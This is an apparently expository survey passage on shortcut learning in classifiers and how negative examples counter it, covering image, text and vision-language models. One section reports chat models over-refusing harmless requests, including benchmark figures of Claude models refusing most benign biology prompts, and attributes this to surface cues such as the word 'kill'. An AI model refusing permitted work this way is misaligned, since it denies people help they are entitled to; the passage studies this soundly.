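This is compatible with the work of Hermann and colleagues, who used the same kernel to prove that linear networks have no bias towards more available features. They also proved that a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, does have such a bias. Both proofs assume very little spread within each class, and the ReLU proof also approximates the kernel with a quadratic. Lim and colleagues argue that real data are too spread out for the assumption about spread to be safe. The two teams also measure different things. Hermann and colleagues vary a feature's scale and test whether the network departs from what the statistics justify. Lim and colleagues vary how common a cluster is, and their linear network is already the best linear fit to its training data. A network can have no bias towards more available features and still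 fail badly when the rare cases become common.

Lim and colleagues then tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They inspected its test predictions by hand to identify the "shortcut label" it had learned. This label aligned better with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than the true label did. The network also predicted the shortcut label more accurately than the true one, but that is weak evidence, since they had chosen the shortcut label to match the network's predictions.

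### How rare a cue can be

In these theories, the cue is present in most of the data. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, found that a text classifier can pick up a much rarer one. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to label excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In a few of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with one chosen name if the review was positive and another if it was negative. They then put these names into about 10,000 test reviews and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the original names.

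When about 0.3% of training reviews contained the chosen names, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor appeared, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the "positive" actor appeared. When 1% of training reviews contained a chosen name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name contradicted the sentiment. The effect was marked even at 0.1%, or about 25 reviews.

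The cue didn't have to match the label perfectly to mislead the classifier. Eshuijs and colleagues kept each name at a frequency of 0.1% but let it appear in some reviews with the other label. When 80% of a name's appearances matched (roughly 20 reviews against 5), it still lowered accuracy by four percentage points on reviews where the name contradicted the label.

Gradient starvation can't be the whole explanation here, because the model learned sentiment well enough to classify 77% of reviews correctly with their original names. A cue that runs through the whole dataset can stop a network from learning the target concept, but a rare cue seems to override a learned concept in the examples where it appears. The model still misclassified many reviews, so plenty of gradient remained for learning an easy cue such as a repeated name.

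Eshuijs and colleagues traced part of the effect to a few attention heads in the model's later layers. Attention heads are components that move information between words. These heads responded to the name and pushed the output towards a label before the model had processed the whole review. When the researchers gave the model a neutral name but copied in the activity that the "negative" name produced along this route, they reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones.

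The experiment used one model and a training set of fixed size, so it doesn't show whether the share or the number of reviews matters. Either way, a team that inspects a random sample of a few hundred curated positives could easily miss a cue this rare.

### Would a different architecture or objective help?

Changing a network's architecture may reduce its bias towards the shortcut without removing it. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) compared three architectures on four standard sets of small images. Each training image had a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels added to it, whose position indicated the image's category. All the networks were almost perfect on test images with the patch and much worse on images without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, followed by fully connected networks. Vision transformers, which split an image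 into pieces and compare them all with one another, lost the most.

That ranking may depend largely on the cue. The shortcut was a position, and convolutional networks tend to be less sensitive to position. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) tested transformers without positional encodings, which mark where each image patch is. According to their results section, these did about as well as convolutional networks, which supports this explanation. But their abstract describes the same transformers as especially prone to the shortcut, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the finding. Both studies found that higher learning rates increased reliance on the shortcut patch. Choosing a convolutional network doesn't protect against shortcuts in general, since Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-18 is convolutional and still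 followed backgrounds.

Changing the loss is another option. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. In their equation, this makes U and S cancel, so each example's α no longer depends on the others. In the toy problem, the network recovered the curved boundary. Lim and colleagues show that this remedy is limited in a linear network, because as the penalty grows, the relative weights on the features approach those produced by squared-error training, which also favours the larger clusters.

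A more radical change is to use a generative classifier. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier instead models what the inputs with each label look like, and picks the label that makes the new input most probable. Some researchers had argued, mostly from work on images, that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested this claim for text in *Generative vs Discriminative?*.

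The first experiment used artificial data in which a cue matched the label 90% of the time, and compared two networks of nearly equal size, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters. The discriminative network had higher worst-group accuracy at every amount of data tested. Adding irrelevant random inputs reduced the generative network's accuracy almost to chance but lowered the discriminative network's only slightly.

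They also rewrote film reviews so that most positive ones used Gen Z slang and most negative ones used Shakespearean English. When the style matched the label in 90% of training examples, a generative version of GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT, a discriminative language model. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. Overall accuracy was between 88% and 93% for every model below, but worst-group accuracy was much lower:

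| Classifier | Medium, trained from scratch | Large, trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 43% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-2, generative | 27% | 37% | 33% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 53% | 54% | 41% |

The pseudo-generative version is trained to predict a text followed by its label, but for a new text it predicts only the label. Kasa and colleagues suggest that it does better because it doesn't have to score the whole text under each label. A fully generative model has to account for everything that typically accompanies a label, including the slang, whereas a discriminative model can ignore whatever it doesn't need to predict the label.

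In principle, both kinds of model approximate the same log odds, so perfect versions of each would rely on the cue equally. The differences arise because the models are imperfect, and they could reverse on other data. The language models also differ in design and pretraining, and Kasa and colleagues trained them with a single random seed, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise. Even the classifier with the best figure in the table got 46% of its worst group wrong.

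## What do negative examples teach that positives cannot?

Changing a network's design or loss doesn't change the training data, so the cue still predicts the label. Negative examples can weaken that link directly. Torralba and Efros give the example of boats. Photographs of boats nearly always show water too, so a classifier can identify boats by detecting water. More photographs of boats won't correct this, because they will also show water. The classifier needs photographs of rivers, lakes and sea without boats, where detecting water gives the wrong answer.

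If every positive example of "boat" contains water, then seeing water multiplies the odds of "boat" by 1 divided by the share of negatives that contain water. That factor is 50 when 2% of the negatives contain water and 2 when half of them do. Adding more examples of boats on water does not change it.

Pictures of empty water can teach a classifier that water alone doesn't indicate a boat. But if the training set has no boats on dry land, the classifier could still learn to require both a hull and water, and then miss a boat on a trailer. It takes positive examples of boats out of water to show that water isn't necessary.

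Torralba and Efros use the boat example as an argument and did not test it experimentally. Testing whether a negative set is large and varied enough would require a huge number of labelled, unbiased negatives, which they didn't have. They did test for negative set bias, the error that results when the negatives in one collection don't represent the negatives in others.

### Testing detectors on unfamiliar negatives

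For each of six image collections, Torralba and Efros trained a car detector and a person detector on 100 positives and 1,000 negatives from that collection. A detector searches images for boxes that contain the object, so its negatives are boxes without it. Each test run had 10 positives from the detector's own collection and 20,000 negatives. The negatives came from that same collection in one version of the test and from a pool of all six in the other. Both versions had the same number of negatives, so guessing would score equally well in each. The table gives average precision in percent.

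| Collection | Cars, own negatives | Cars, pooled negatives | People, own negatives | People, pooled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

For the first three collections, average precision fell by 15% to 22% of its original value. The positives came from the same source in both versions of the test, so the detectors must have mistaken some of the unfamiliar negatives for cars and people. The pool also contained negatives from each detector's own collection, so a test with only unfamiliar negatives might have produced a larger drop.

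Torralba and Efros think ImageNet's detectors were an exception because its negatives are so varied. These detectors even did slightly better on the pool, perhaps because ImageNet's own negatives were harder than average. Torralba and Efros suggest that Caltech-101 and MSRC were exceptions because they are too easy. They describe MSRC as showing no drop, but their figures show drops of 6% for cars and 7% for people.

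An unchanged score is therefore hard to interpret. The classifier may have learned from good negatives, or the positives may be so distinctive that almost any rule would find them.

These detectors relied on hand-designed edge and shape features, so better features might have solved the problem. Tommasi and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, using features from a deep convolutional network. They trained classifiers to recognise cows in one image collection and tested them on three others. In the standard test, both the cows and the negatives came from the new collection. In a second test, the cows still came from the new collection, but the negatives came from the training collection.

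With one set of deep features, a cow classifier trained on the MSRCORID collection had an average precision of 97% on its own collection and 23% on the others. With familiar negatives, its precision on the others rose to 60%, so about half of the drop was due to the negatives and the rest to the cows. For a classifier trained on SUN, familiar negatives cut the relative drop from 67% to 31%. They made little difference for the other two collections. The PASCAL classifier had only a small drop to begin with, and the one trained on ETH80, a set of laboratory photographs, failed on new cows with either set of negatives. Each test had only 18 cows, but the two large changes are unlikely to be noise.

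### Models that answer yes

A dataset can end up short of negatives even when nobody set out to collect positives. In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it. People wrote the questions for the first large dataset of this kind while looking at the pictures, and people rarely ask about objects they can see are absent, such as a clock tower. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal and colleagues (2017) pointed out that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the picture, scored 87%.

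Later vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model, had a similar bias. They often described objects that weren't in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced a test for this error, called POPE, in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 pictures from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects, and asked six questions about each, in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer was "yes" to three and "no" to the other three.

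Three of the five models tested answered "yes" between 95% and 100% of the time. Their accuracy was therefore close to 50%, although they got almost every question about a real object right.

Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, by taking the most common objects in the collection, or by taking objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of a question about skis for a snowboarding scene. The best of the five models, InstructBLIP, was 89% accurate with random objects, 81% with common ones and 74% with ones that often appear with the objects shown. Its accuracy on objects that were present hardly changed. As with the car detectors, the score depended heavily on which negatives were in the test.

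The mistakes also followed the training data. Most of these models had learned to follow instructions from data built on COCO. For the four models Li and colleagues analysed, roughly half of the hallucinated objects in a picture were among the ten most common of COCO's 80 kinds of object. A model that has seen many tables with chairs, and few questions about tables without chairs, can use the table as evidence of a chair.

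A model's tendency to answer "yes" could be a response habit that has little to do with what it detects. Li and colleagues compared the answers of the two more balanced models with the captions those models generated. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445, five of which appeared in its captions. For these two models, the answers seem to reflect how they would describe the picture anyway. The comparison can't rule out a response habit in the three models that answered "yes" to nearly everything.

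All five models date from 2023, and newer scores should be interpreted with care. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* points out that researchers can extract a yes-or-no answer in several ways, such as searching the generated text for "yes" or "no". It could not verify which method any of the published baselines it surveyed had used. Some differences between reported scores may therefore come from the extraction method.

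### Adding instructions with the answer no

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*) blamed models' habit of answering "yes" on training sets that contained only positive instructions, meaning questions and requests that fit the picture. They had GPT-4 write about 400,000 instructions, including negative ones that don't fit. The negative instructions mention an object that isn't there, give a real object the wrong attributes, or get a fact wrong, such as a name or a date.

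They then varied the share of negative instructions in training and tested the resulting models on questions with yes-or-no answers.

| Training instructions | Accuracy on positive questions | Accuracy on negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | Nearly 100% | Under 10% |
| Two positive to one negative | 95% | At least 50% |
| Equal numbers | 92% | At least 80% |
| One positive to two negative | 87% | At least 80% |
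| Only negative | 10% | At least 90% |

Accuracy on positive questions falls with every increase in negative examples, so Liu and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that equal numbers of positive and negative examples work best for both kinds of question. Equal numbers still look like a good compromise, since using them lowers accuracy on positive questions by only a few points and raises it a great deal on negative ones.

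The first and last rows are nearly the reverse of each other. A model trained on one answer mostly gives that answer, so some of the improvement in the middle rows could come from the model answering "no" more often. That can't explain the whole result, because a model that ignored its input could not do well on both kinds of question. But the model could still be using the wrong part of the input. GPT-4's misleading instructions may be worded differently from its accurate ones, and testing the model without the pictures would show whether it relies on that difference.

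The benefit carried over to questions that GPT-4 hadn't written. On MME, a human-annotated benchmark, the model mPLUG-Owl improved from 55% to 78% on negative questions and from 62% to 69% on positive ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the second gain to the greater variety of tasks in their data. But on POPE, the improved model's accuracy fell from 86% when the absent objects were random to 65% when they were objects that usually appear with those in the image. Training on many negatives had taught it to answer "no", but it still struggled with the negatives most similar to positives.

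Wrong attributes were also harder than missing objects. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the accuracy of free-text answers from 0 to 10. The improved model scored 8.9 when the instruction mentioned an absent object and 6.5 when the instruction misdescribed an object that was present. To reject a wrong description such as "the woman in blue trousers", a model has to check the trousers as well as find a woman.

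### Captions without negation

Image captions are also mostly positive statements, because people describe what a picture shows and seldom list what it lacks. CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model, learned from such captions. Training adjusted its image encoder and text encoder so that a picture and its own caption get a high similarity score.

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models understand words like "no" and "not". In their main test, a model chooses the correct description of a picture from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The correct description may say that something is present, that something is absent, or both. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) report that CLIP, on the test's COCO pictures, chose correctly 69.1% of the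 time when the right answer was affirmative, 39.3% when it was mixed, and 6.8% when it was purely negative.

CLIP scores well below the 25% or so expected from a model that was only confused by negation, because it matches the nouns and ignores the "no". Given a picture of a dog in a kitchen, it may score "There is no dog" above "There is no bus", because the first mentions something in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder represents affirmative and negated captions about the same object in overlapping ways. They call this preference for whatever a caption mentions "affirmation bias". Larger versions of the model, with up to 632 million parameters instead of 86 million, did no better.

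To test whether the captions were the cause, Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on about 10 million pictures. They did the same with NegCLIP, a version other researchers had trained to be more sensitive to how words combine. One condition used the original captions. Another used captions to which a language model had added mentions of absent objects, after an object detector checked that they were absent. The last condition added multiple-choice questions with three wrong captions that were close to the right one. The table gives accuracy on the four-option COCO test.

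| Further training | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| Original captions | 34.7% | 28.9% |
| Captions with negation | 47.3% | 40.4% |
| Captions with negation, plus multiple choice | 54.4% | 56.2% |

In the second row, which is the control, millions of additional affirmative captions made CLIP worse at the test and barely changed NegCLIP, so the gains in the last two rows came from the negative statements. The best model still got 44% of the questions wrong.

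Narrow negatives can also teach a new shortcut. ConCLIP, another variant, learned negation from captions that followed one fixed template. It separates "not a dog" from "a dog", but Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives nearly the same representation to "not a dog" and "not a cat". It had learned to recognise that a sentence was negated, but not to represent what was negated.

*Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that scarce data are only part of the explanation, and that the way these models compare pictures with text also matters. Results from Pokhrel and colleagues support this. They left CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained only a small text model, with about 2 million parameters, to pick out which words in a caption are negated. For a caption such as "no chair", their method measures the evidence e that the picture contains a chair. One version then scores the caption as

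2c − e

where c is a reference value that separates strong evidence from weak. The more the picture looks as if it contains a chair, the lower the score for "no chair". Another version, which compares the evidence for all the objects mentioned in the four options, raised accuracy on the COCO test from 24.8% to 82.4% for a CLIP model trained on a different collection.

So CLIP could already detect the chair but had no way to make the word "no" reverse the effect of that evidence. The correction does this outside the encoders. Whether units inside a network can count a missing concept as evidence (encoded absence) is a separate question. The correction can't determine whether a fruit is "not in a bowl" just from detecting a fruit and a bowl, and its best results depend on having rival options to compare.

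Negation also works differently across languages. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested another correction in seven languages. Its effect varied, with substantial improvements in English, Greek, Spanish and Tagalog.

Models that answer questions in text do better than CLIP, but they still have trouble with negation. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) rewrote existing questions about pictures in negated form, producing 7,379 questions with two options each. They tested 20 models and found that accuracy was substantially lower than on the original questions. As models got larger, accuracy first fell and then rose.

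*Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested newer models on the same questions. With a plain prompt, three models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 65.1% and 73.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two smaller models scored 61.2% and 51.0%. Adding an outline of the question's structure and a one-sentence strategy to the prompt raised the 8-billion-parameter models' scores to between 75.5% and 79.1%. This suggests that these models often had the visual information they needed but misread the question.

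A simpler instruction was much less reliable. Cai and colleagues told the models to remove the negation, answer the positive question, and then choose the other option. This lowered the smallest Qwen model's score from 51.0% to 29.8%, possibly because the model answered the positive question but didn't then switch its answer.

The largest model in that study, GPT-4o, is now well behind the best systems. It scored 56.6% with a plain prompt on a separate set of 1,000 questions that express negation without words such as "not". These results show that the problem persists in recent small models, but they are poor evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

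### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, where a chat model refuses harmless requests, can arise in much the same way. A model trained to refuse harmful requests acts partly as a classifier whose target concept is harmful intent. Its developers can collect clear positives, such as requests for help with violence. But if most of the harmless examples are about recipes and homework, words such as "kill" separate the two sets almost as well as intent does. The model may then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Like water without a boat, that request contains the cue but not the target concept.

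Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to test whether models refuse safe prompts. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which use words that also occur in dangerous requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

Newer models seem to have largely overcome the problem on these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated for the six models it examined. But developers have known about these tests for years, so high scores may partly reflect training on similar prompts.

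Results in biology are much worse for some models. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models research prompts, including 12 that it classed as benign, and ran each of those five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of the benign trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. With only 12 prompts from one field, these figures are weak evidence of how often the models refuse in general. They also don't establish the cause. A developer might have deliberately chosen a threshold that produces many false alarms in biology because a single miss could do so much harm.

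Low refusal rates need the same careful interpretation. Mistral Large 3 refused in 0.6% of the 180 trials, but two-thirds of those trials used prompts from outside the benign tier. A model that almost never refuses will do well on benign requests for the same reason that a model that always outputs "yes" does well on questions about objects that are present. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate was 0.6% under the standard framing of the prompts and 86.7% under another. Reliance on surface cues would produce this kind of shift, although a change of framing can also legitimately change what a request means.

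### Learning from plausible wrong answers

Language models usually learn first to predict large amounts of text, then from good answers, and only afterwards from comparisons between better and worse ones, so they see few explicit negatives until late in training. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tried to measure what wrong answers contribute by separating them from right ones.

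Their method, Likra, trains two versions of the same pretrained model. One learns to produce right answers to a set of questions and the other learns to produce wrong answers. To answer a new multiple-choice question, Likra scores each option by

log p(answer | question, right-answer model) − log p(answer | question, wrong-answer model)

and chooses the highest. This has the same form as the first term in the formula for the log odds, with right answers as the positives and wrong answers as the negatives.

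The main experiment used ARC, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. The table compares the original model, a version trained only on right answers, and Likra. HellaSwag is a second test, in which a model chooses the best continuation of a short text.

| Model and test | Original | Right answers only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
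| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the gain on ARC came when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points for Mistral 7B. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Likra also worked about as well when the original model replaced the one trained on right answers, leaving wrong answers as the only additional training data.

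Plausible wrong answers helped most, such as "salt water" for the question "Which substance is a compound?" Wrong answers taken from other science questions helped less, but even unrelated text from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano", brought accuracy to about 70%.

Hamdan and Yuret traced the difference to how training changed the probability of each kind of answer. Training on right answers made them more likely but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers more likely and right answers less likely, even though this additional training included no right answers. Subtracting the score of the model trained on wrong answers therefore lowered the scores of plausible wrong answers, which the model trained on right answers was worst at rejecting.

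A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed to answer more than a thousand new questions. Hamdan and Yuret infer that the pretrained model already encoded many of the answers, and that training on negatives taught it to separate true statements from plausible false ones. This is reasonable given the ARC results, but other explanations could account for part of the gain. Subtracting the second model's score cancels factors, such as common wording, that make a phrase likely whether or not it is correct, which might explain why even unrelated text helped.

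The wrong options might also have a recognisable style. HellaSwag is especially vulnerable to this, because people wrote its right endings and a language model generated the wrong ones. A model trained on the wrong endings could learn the shortcut of detecting machine-written text. A partial-input baseline, given only the answers without the questions, would show how much of the 96.3% could come from style. Likra's results are also limited to multiple choice, since its two-model design makes it hard to generate text.

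## Can a classifier infer the label from what is missing?

A classifier that rejects HellaSwag's machine-written endings by their style would infer that any ending without that style is right, even a wrong one that a person wrote.

Builders want a classifier to make some inferences from what is missing. A dog detector, for example, should reject a photograph because it contains no dog. But the detector may also learn to accept a photograph because it lacks a marker, meaning any cue that the negatives in the training set share. If the negatives all come from a stock library that watermarks its pictures, and the positives have no watermark, the detector can accept any photograph without one. This rule labels every training photograph correctly, but in use it also accepts unwatermarked photographs of bicycles and blank walls.

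With only two labels, "reject anything with a watermark" and "accept anything without one" are the same rule. So any classifier that treats a marker as evidence for the negative label also treats its absence as evidence for the positive label. This causes errors on examples that have neither the marker nor the target concept, which the classifier must still label even though the training set may contain almost no negatives like them.

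### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,900 positives and 100 negatives. A marker appears in 96 of the negatives and in none of the positives. The classifier can also detect a true cue, which is real but imperfect evidence of the target concept, in 95% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. In use, the classifier is given 100 positives and 900 negatives, and only 5% of these negatives have the marker.

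| Rule | Training error | Training error, equal class weights | Precision in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if the marker is missing | 0.2% | 2% | 10.5% |
| Positive if the true cue is present | 5.25% | 7.5% | 51.4% |
| Always positive | 5% | 50% | 10% |

The missing-marker rule makes only four training errors, on the four negatives without the marker. The true cue leads to 105 errors, because it misses 95 positives and wrongly accepts 10 negatives. That is worse than always answering "positive", which makes 100 errors.

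With equal class weights, the overall error is the average of the error rates on positives and negatives. Always answering "positive" then gives an error of 50%. But the missing-marker rule still has a lower error than the true cue, averaging 2%, with no errors on positives and 4% on negatives.

In use, the missing-marker rule accepts all 100 positives and the 855 negatives without the marker, so its precision is 100/955, barely better than accepting everything. The true cue accepts 95 positives and 90 negatives, for a precision of 95/185.

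Adding 1,800 varied negatives, 5% of them with the marker, brings the training set to 1,900 negatives, of which 1,714 lack the marker. The missing-marker rule then misclassifies 90% of negatives, and its balanced error rises to about 45%. The true cue's error stays at 7.5% if the cue is as reliable on the new negatives as on the old ones.

The true cue would become the better rule after far fewer varied negatives, about 14 with equal class weights and about 119 without them. By contrast, adding 1,800 negatives like the original ones, 96% of them marked, would leave the missing-marker rule's balanced error at 2%.

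Combining cues, as real networks do, doesn't solve the problem here. Suppose the marker and the true cue occur independently within each class. About 99 examples in the original training set have neither, and 95 of them are positives. The best possible classifier therefore gives such an example a 96% chance of being positive. Equal class weights reduce this to 58%, so the classifier still labels the example positive. Since it also rejects everything with the marker, it gives exactly the same answers as the missing-marker rule. Including the 1,800 varied negatives lowers the chance that an example with neither cue is positive to 6%.

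The combined classifier's scores separate positives from negatives better than its yes-or-no answers do, because it scores an unmarked example higher when the true cue is present. Its AUC in use is about 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the missing-marker rule, so raising the threshold for a "yes" would fix most of its mistakes. This only works if the network has learned the true cue, and a marker that correctly predicts 1,996 of 2,000 labels can prevent that through gradient starvation.

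### How a unit can respond to something absent

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define what it means for a single unit in a network to use an absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a particular input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the unit's activation:

activation(input with the concept) < activation(input without the concept)

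A unit encodes the absence of a concept only if the concept suppresses it. A unit that ignores cats has the same activation with or without a cat, so it doesn't encode the absence of cats.

A network needs two things to build such a unit. It needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation that keeps the new unit on when the concept is missing. With a ReLU unit, the simplest version is

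z = max(0, b − w h)

where h is the activation of the concept detector, w is positive, and b is the positive source. If b is 1 and w is 2, then z is 1 when the detector is off and zero once h reaches 0.5. The positive source can be a constant, another concept that is present, or an average over the previous layer. If it is another concept, the unit responds to a combination such as "fur, but no spaniel's snout".

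Flies may use a similar arrangement. In a standard model of their motion vision, one detector responds to rightward movement and another to leftward movement, and the output is the first signal minus the second. The output is high when things move right and nothing moves left. This helps the fly distinguish ordinary rightward motion from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once.

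To check that training can produce such a unit, Hesse and colleagues generated 20,000 small images with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels each. Half also contained one green pixel. A two-layer network had one output for "green pixel" and another for "no green pixel". The network had no constant terms, so the second output could only become positive in response to pixels in the image. After training, this output had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. Its average activation was 0.22 on images without a green pixel and fell to −0.11 when the researchers added one to the same images.

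The network didn't train reliably, so the reported result is the best of five attempts. That is enough to show that ordinary training can produce the construction. Inferring the label from the absence of a green pixel was also the correct rule in this task, since the label meant "no green pixel".

### Suppression in networks trained on photographs

Hesse and colleagues then tested networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. For every channel (a filter applied across the whole image) in each network's final layer before the classifier, they found the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the channel's activation again. The patch was either random or cut from a region that activated the channel especially strongly or weakly. The table gives averages over channels for two convolutional networks.

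| Patch | ResNet-50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 2.98 |
| Random | 0.16 | 2.68 |
| Most activating | 0.25 | 3.88 |
| Least activating | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Any patch covers part of the picture and adds unnatural edges, but random patches had little effect on activation. The least-activating patches reduced it much more, so their content must have suppressed the channels. The drop was smaller in a vision transformer, from −0.18 with random patches to −0.24 with the least-activating ones.

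In ResNet-50, the effect was statistically significant in 2,036 of 2,048 channels, so finding it in any one channel doesn't reveal much about that channel. Some suppression was also to be expected because the researchers had searched for the patches with the lowest activation. It would be more useful to know how far these signals affect the network's answers.

To find out, they took images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, identified the most important channel for each, and pasted the eight patches that activated that channel least along the image's border. The network's prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch cut from a photograph of a monkey can add evidence for "monkey". In a stricter version, the researchers prevented every unit's activation from rising above its level in the original image, so the patches could only suppress activations.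 The prediction then changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the effect therefore disappears when the patches can't add evidence, though a smaller effect of suppression remains.

Many of these absences are probably legitimate evidence. In one channel important for recognising Border Collies, parts of Border Collies increased the response and parts of Leonbergers, another breed, suppressed it. If a dog must be one or the other, finding no sign of a Leonberger is a good reason to favour "Border Collie". Hesse and colleagues describe the same pattern in other channels, but they selected the clearest patches by hand, so these examples don't measure how common the pattern is.

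The same mechanism produces a shortcut when the missing feature is an acquisition artefact. A network cannot distinguish ruling out a similar dog from ruling out a photographer's watermark.

### Malignant because the patch is missing

Some benign images in the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs show coloured patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this link between patches and benign lesions by adding an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. If malignant lesions are the positives, the patch marks the known negatives, and its absence becomes evidence of cancer.

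Their network, a variant of ResNet-50, was 99% accurate on validation images with the same arrangement. On images without patches, its accuracy was 51% because it labelled almost everything malignant, including 96% of the benign lesions and 99% of the malignant ones. When the researchers put the patches on malignant images instead, it missed every malignant lesion.

Standard explanation methods would only partly reveal this rule. An attribution map shows how much each pixel in an image contributed to an output. Integrated Gradients, the method used here, fades the image in from black and adds up how much each pixel changes the output along the way. Researchers normally compute the map for the predicted or correct label, so for a malignant image it would show which pixels raised or lowered the "malignant" score. The missing patch has no pixels, so the map can only highlight what is present,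 such as the lesion.

Non-target attribution avoids this by computing the map for a label on images that belong to a different label. The researchers took a benign image with a patch and asked which pixels affected the "malignant" score. Because the patch was present, the map could register its effect, giving it strong negative attribution. The patch was lowering the "malignant" score, so the score would rise without it.

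Negative attribution can also be noise, so Hesse and colleagues checked it by adding a patch to malignant images. The average activation of the "malignant" output fell from −0.06 to −0.73. This direct test gives better evidence than attribution, but it requires knowing what to add. Non-target attribution can help identify candidates if the cue appears somewhere in the images.

The difference also matters for removing the shortcut. The network had separate outputs for "benign" and "malignant", so a patch could affect the answer by raising one or lowering the other. A common correction, which Hesse and colleagues call presence debiasing, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the patch region influences the score for the correct label. Patches appeared only on benign images, so the penalty covered their effect on the "benign" score, but they could still lower the "malignant" score. Hesse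 and colleagues compared this method with a version that also penalised the effect on the "malignant" score, using non-target attribution, and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Penalty during training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Average, no patches | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Presence only | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
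| Presence and absence | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The network trained with the penalty still relied on the patch. Adding a patch to malignant lesions cut its accuracy on them from 0.88 to 0.43, as the last column shows. Hesse and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that their penalty removed the bias. They base this conclusion on an identical network trained on images without any patches, which also averaged 0.81.

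A weaker correlation was even easier to miss. When only half of the training samples had the bias, the uncorrected network scored 0.82 on images without patches, which seemed to show no problem, but its accuracy was 0.41 when the patches were on malignant images instead of benign ones. The presence penalty raised this to 0.46, and penalising absence too raised it to 0.64. A test for this sort of shortcut needs to include images in which the cue points to the wrong label, because removing the cue from every image isn't enough to reveal it.

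The penalty needs a mask showing where the patch is in each image, and the researchers chose the penalty's strength by testing on unbiased data. A team that doesn't suspect the patches would have neither. The extra maps also roughly doubled the compute needed for training.

### Detectors that take new fakes for photographs

The skin-lesion researchers created their marker on purpose, but a marker can also arise by accident, as it does with detectors of generated images. When the target concept is "genuine photograph", the positives are photographs, and the negatives usually come from whichever image generator the builders had available.

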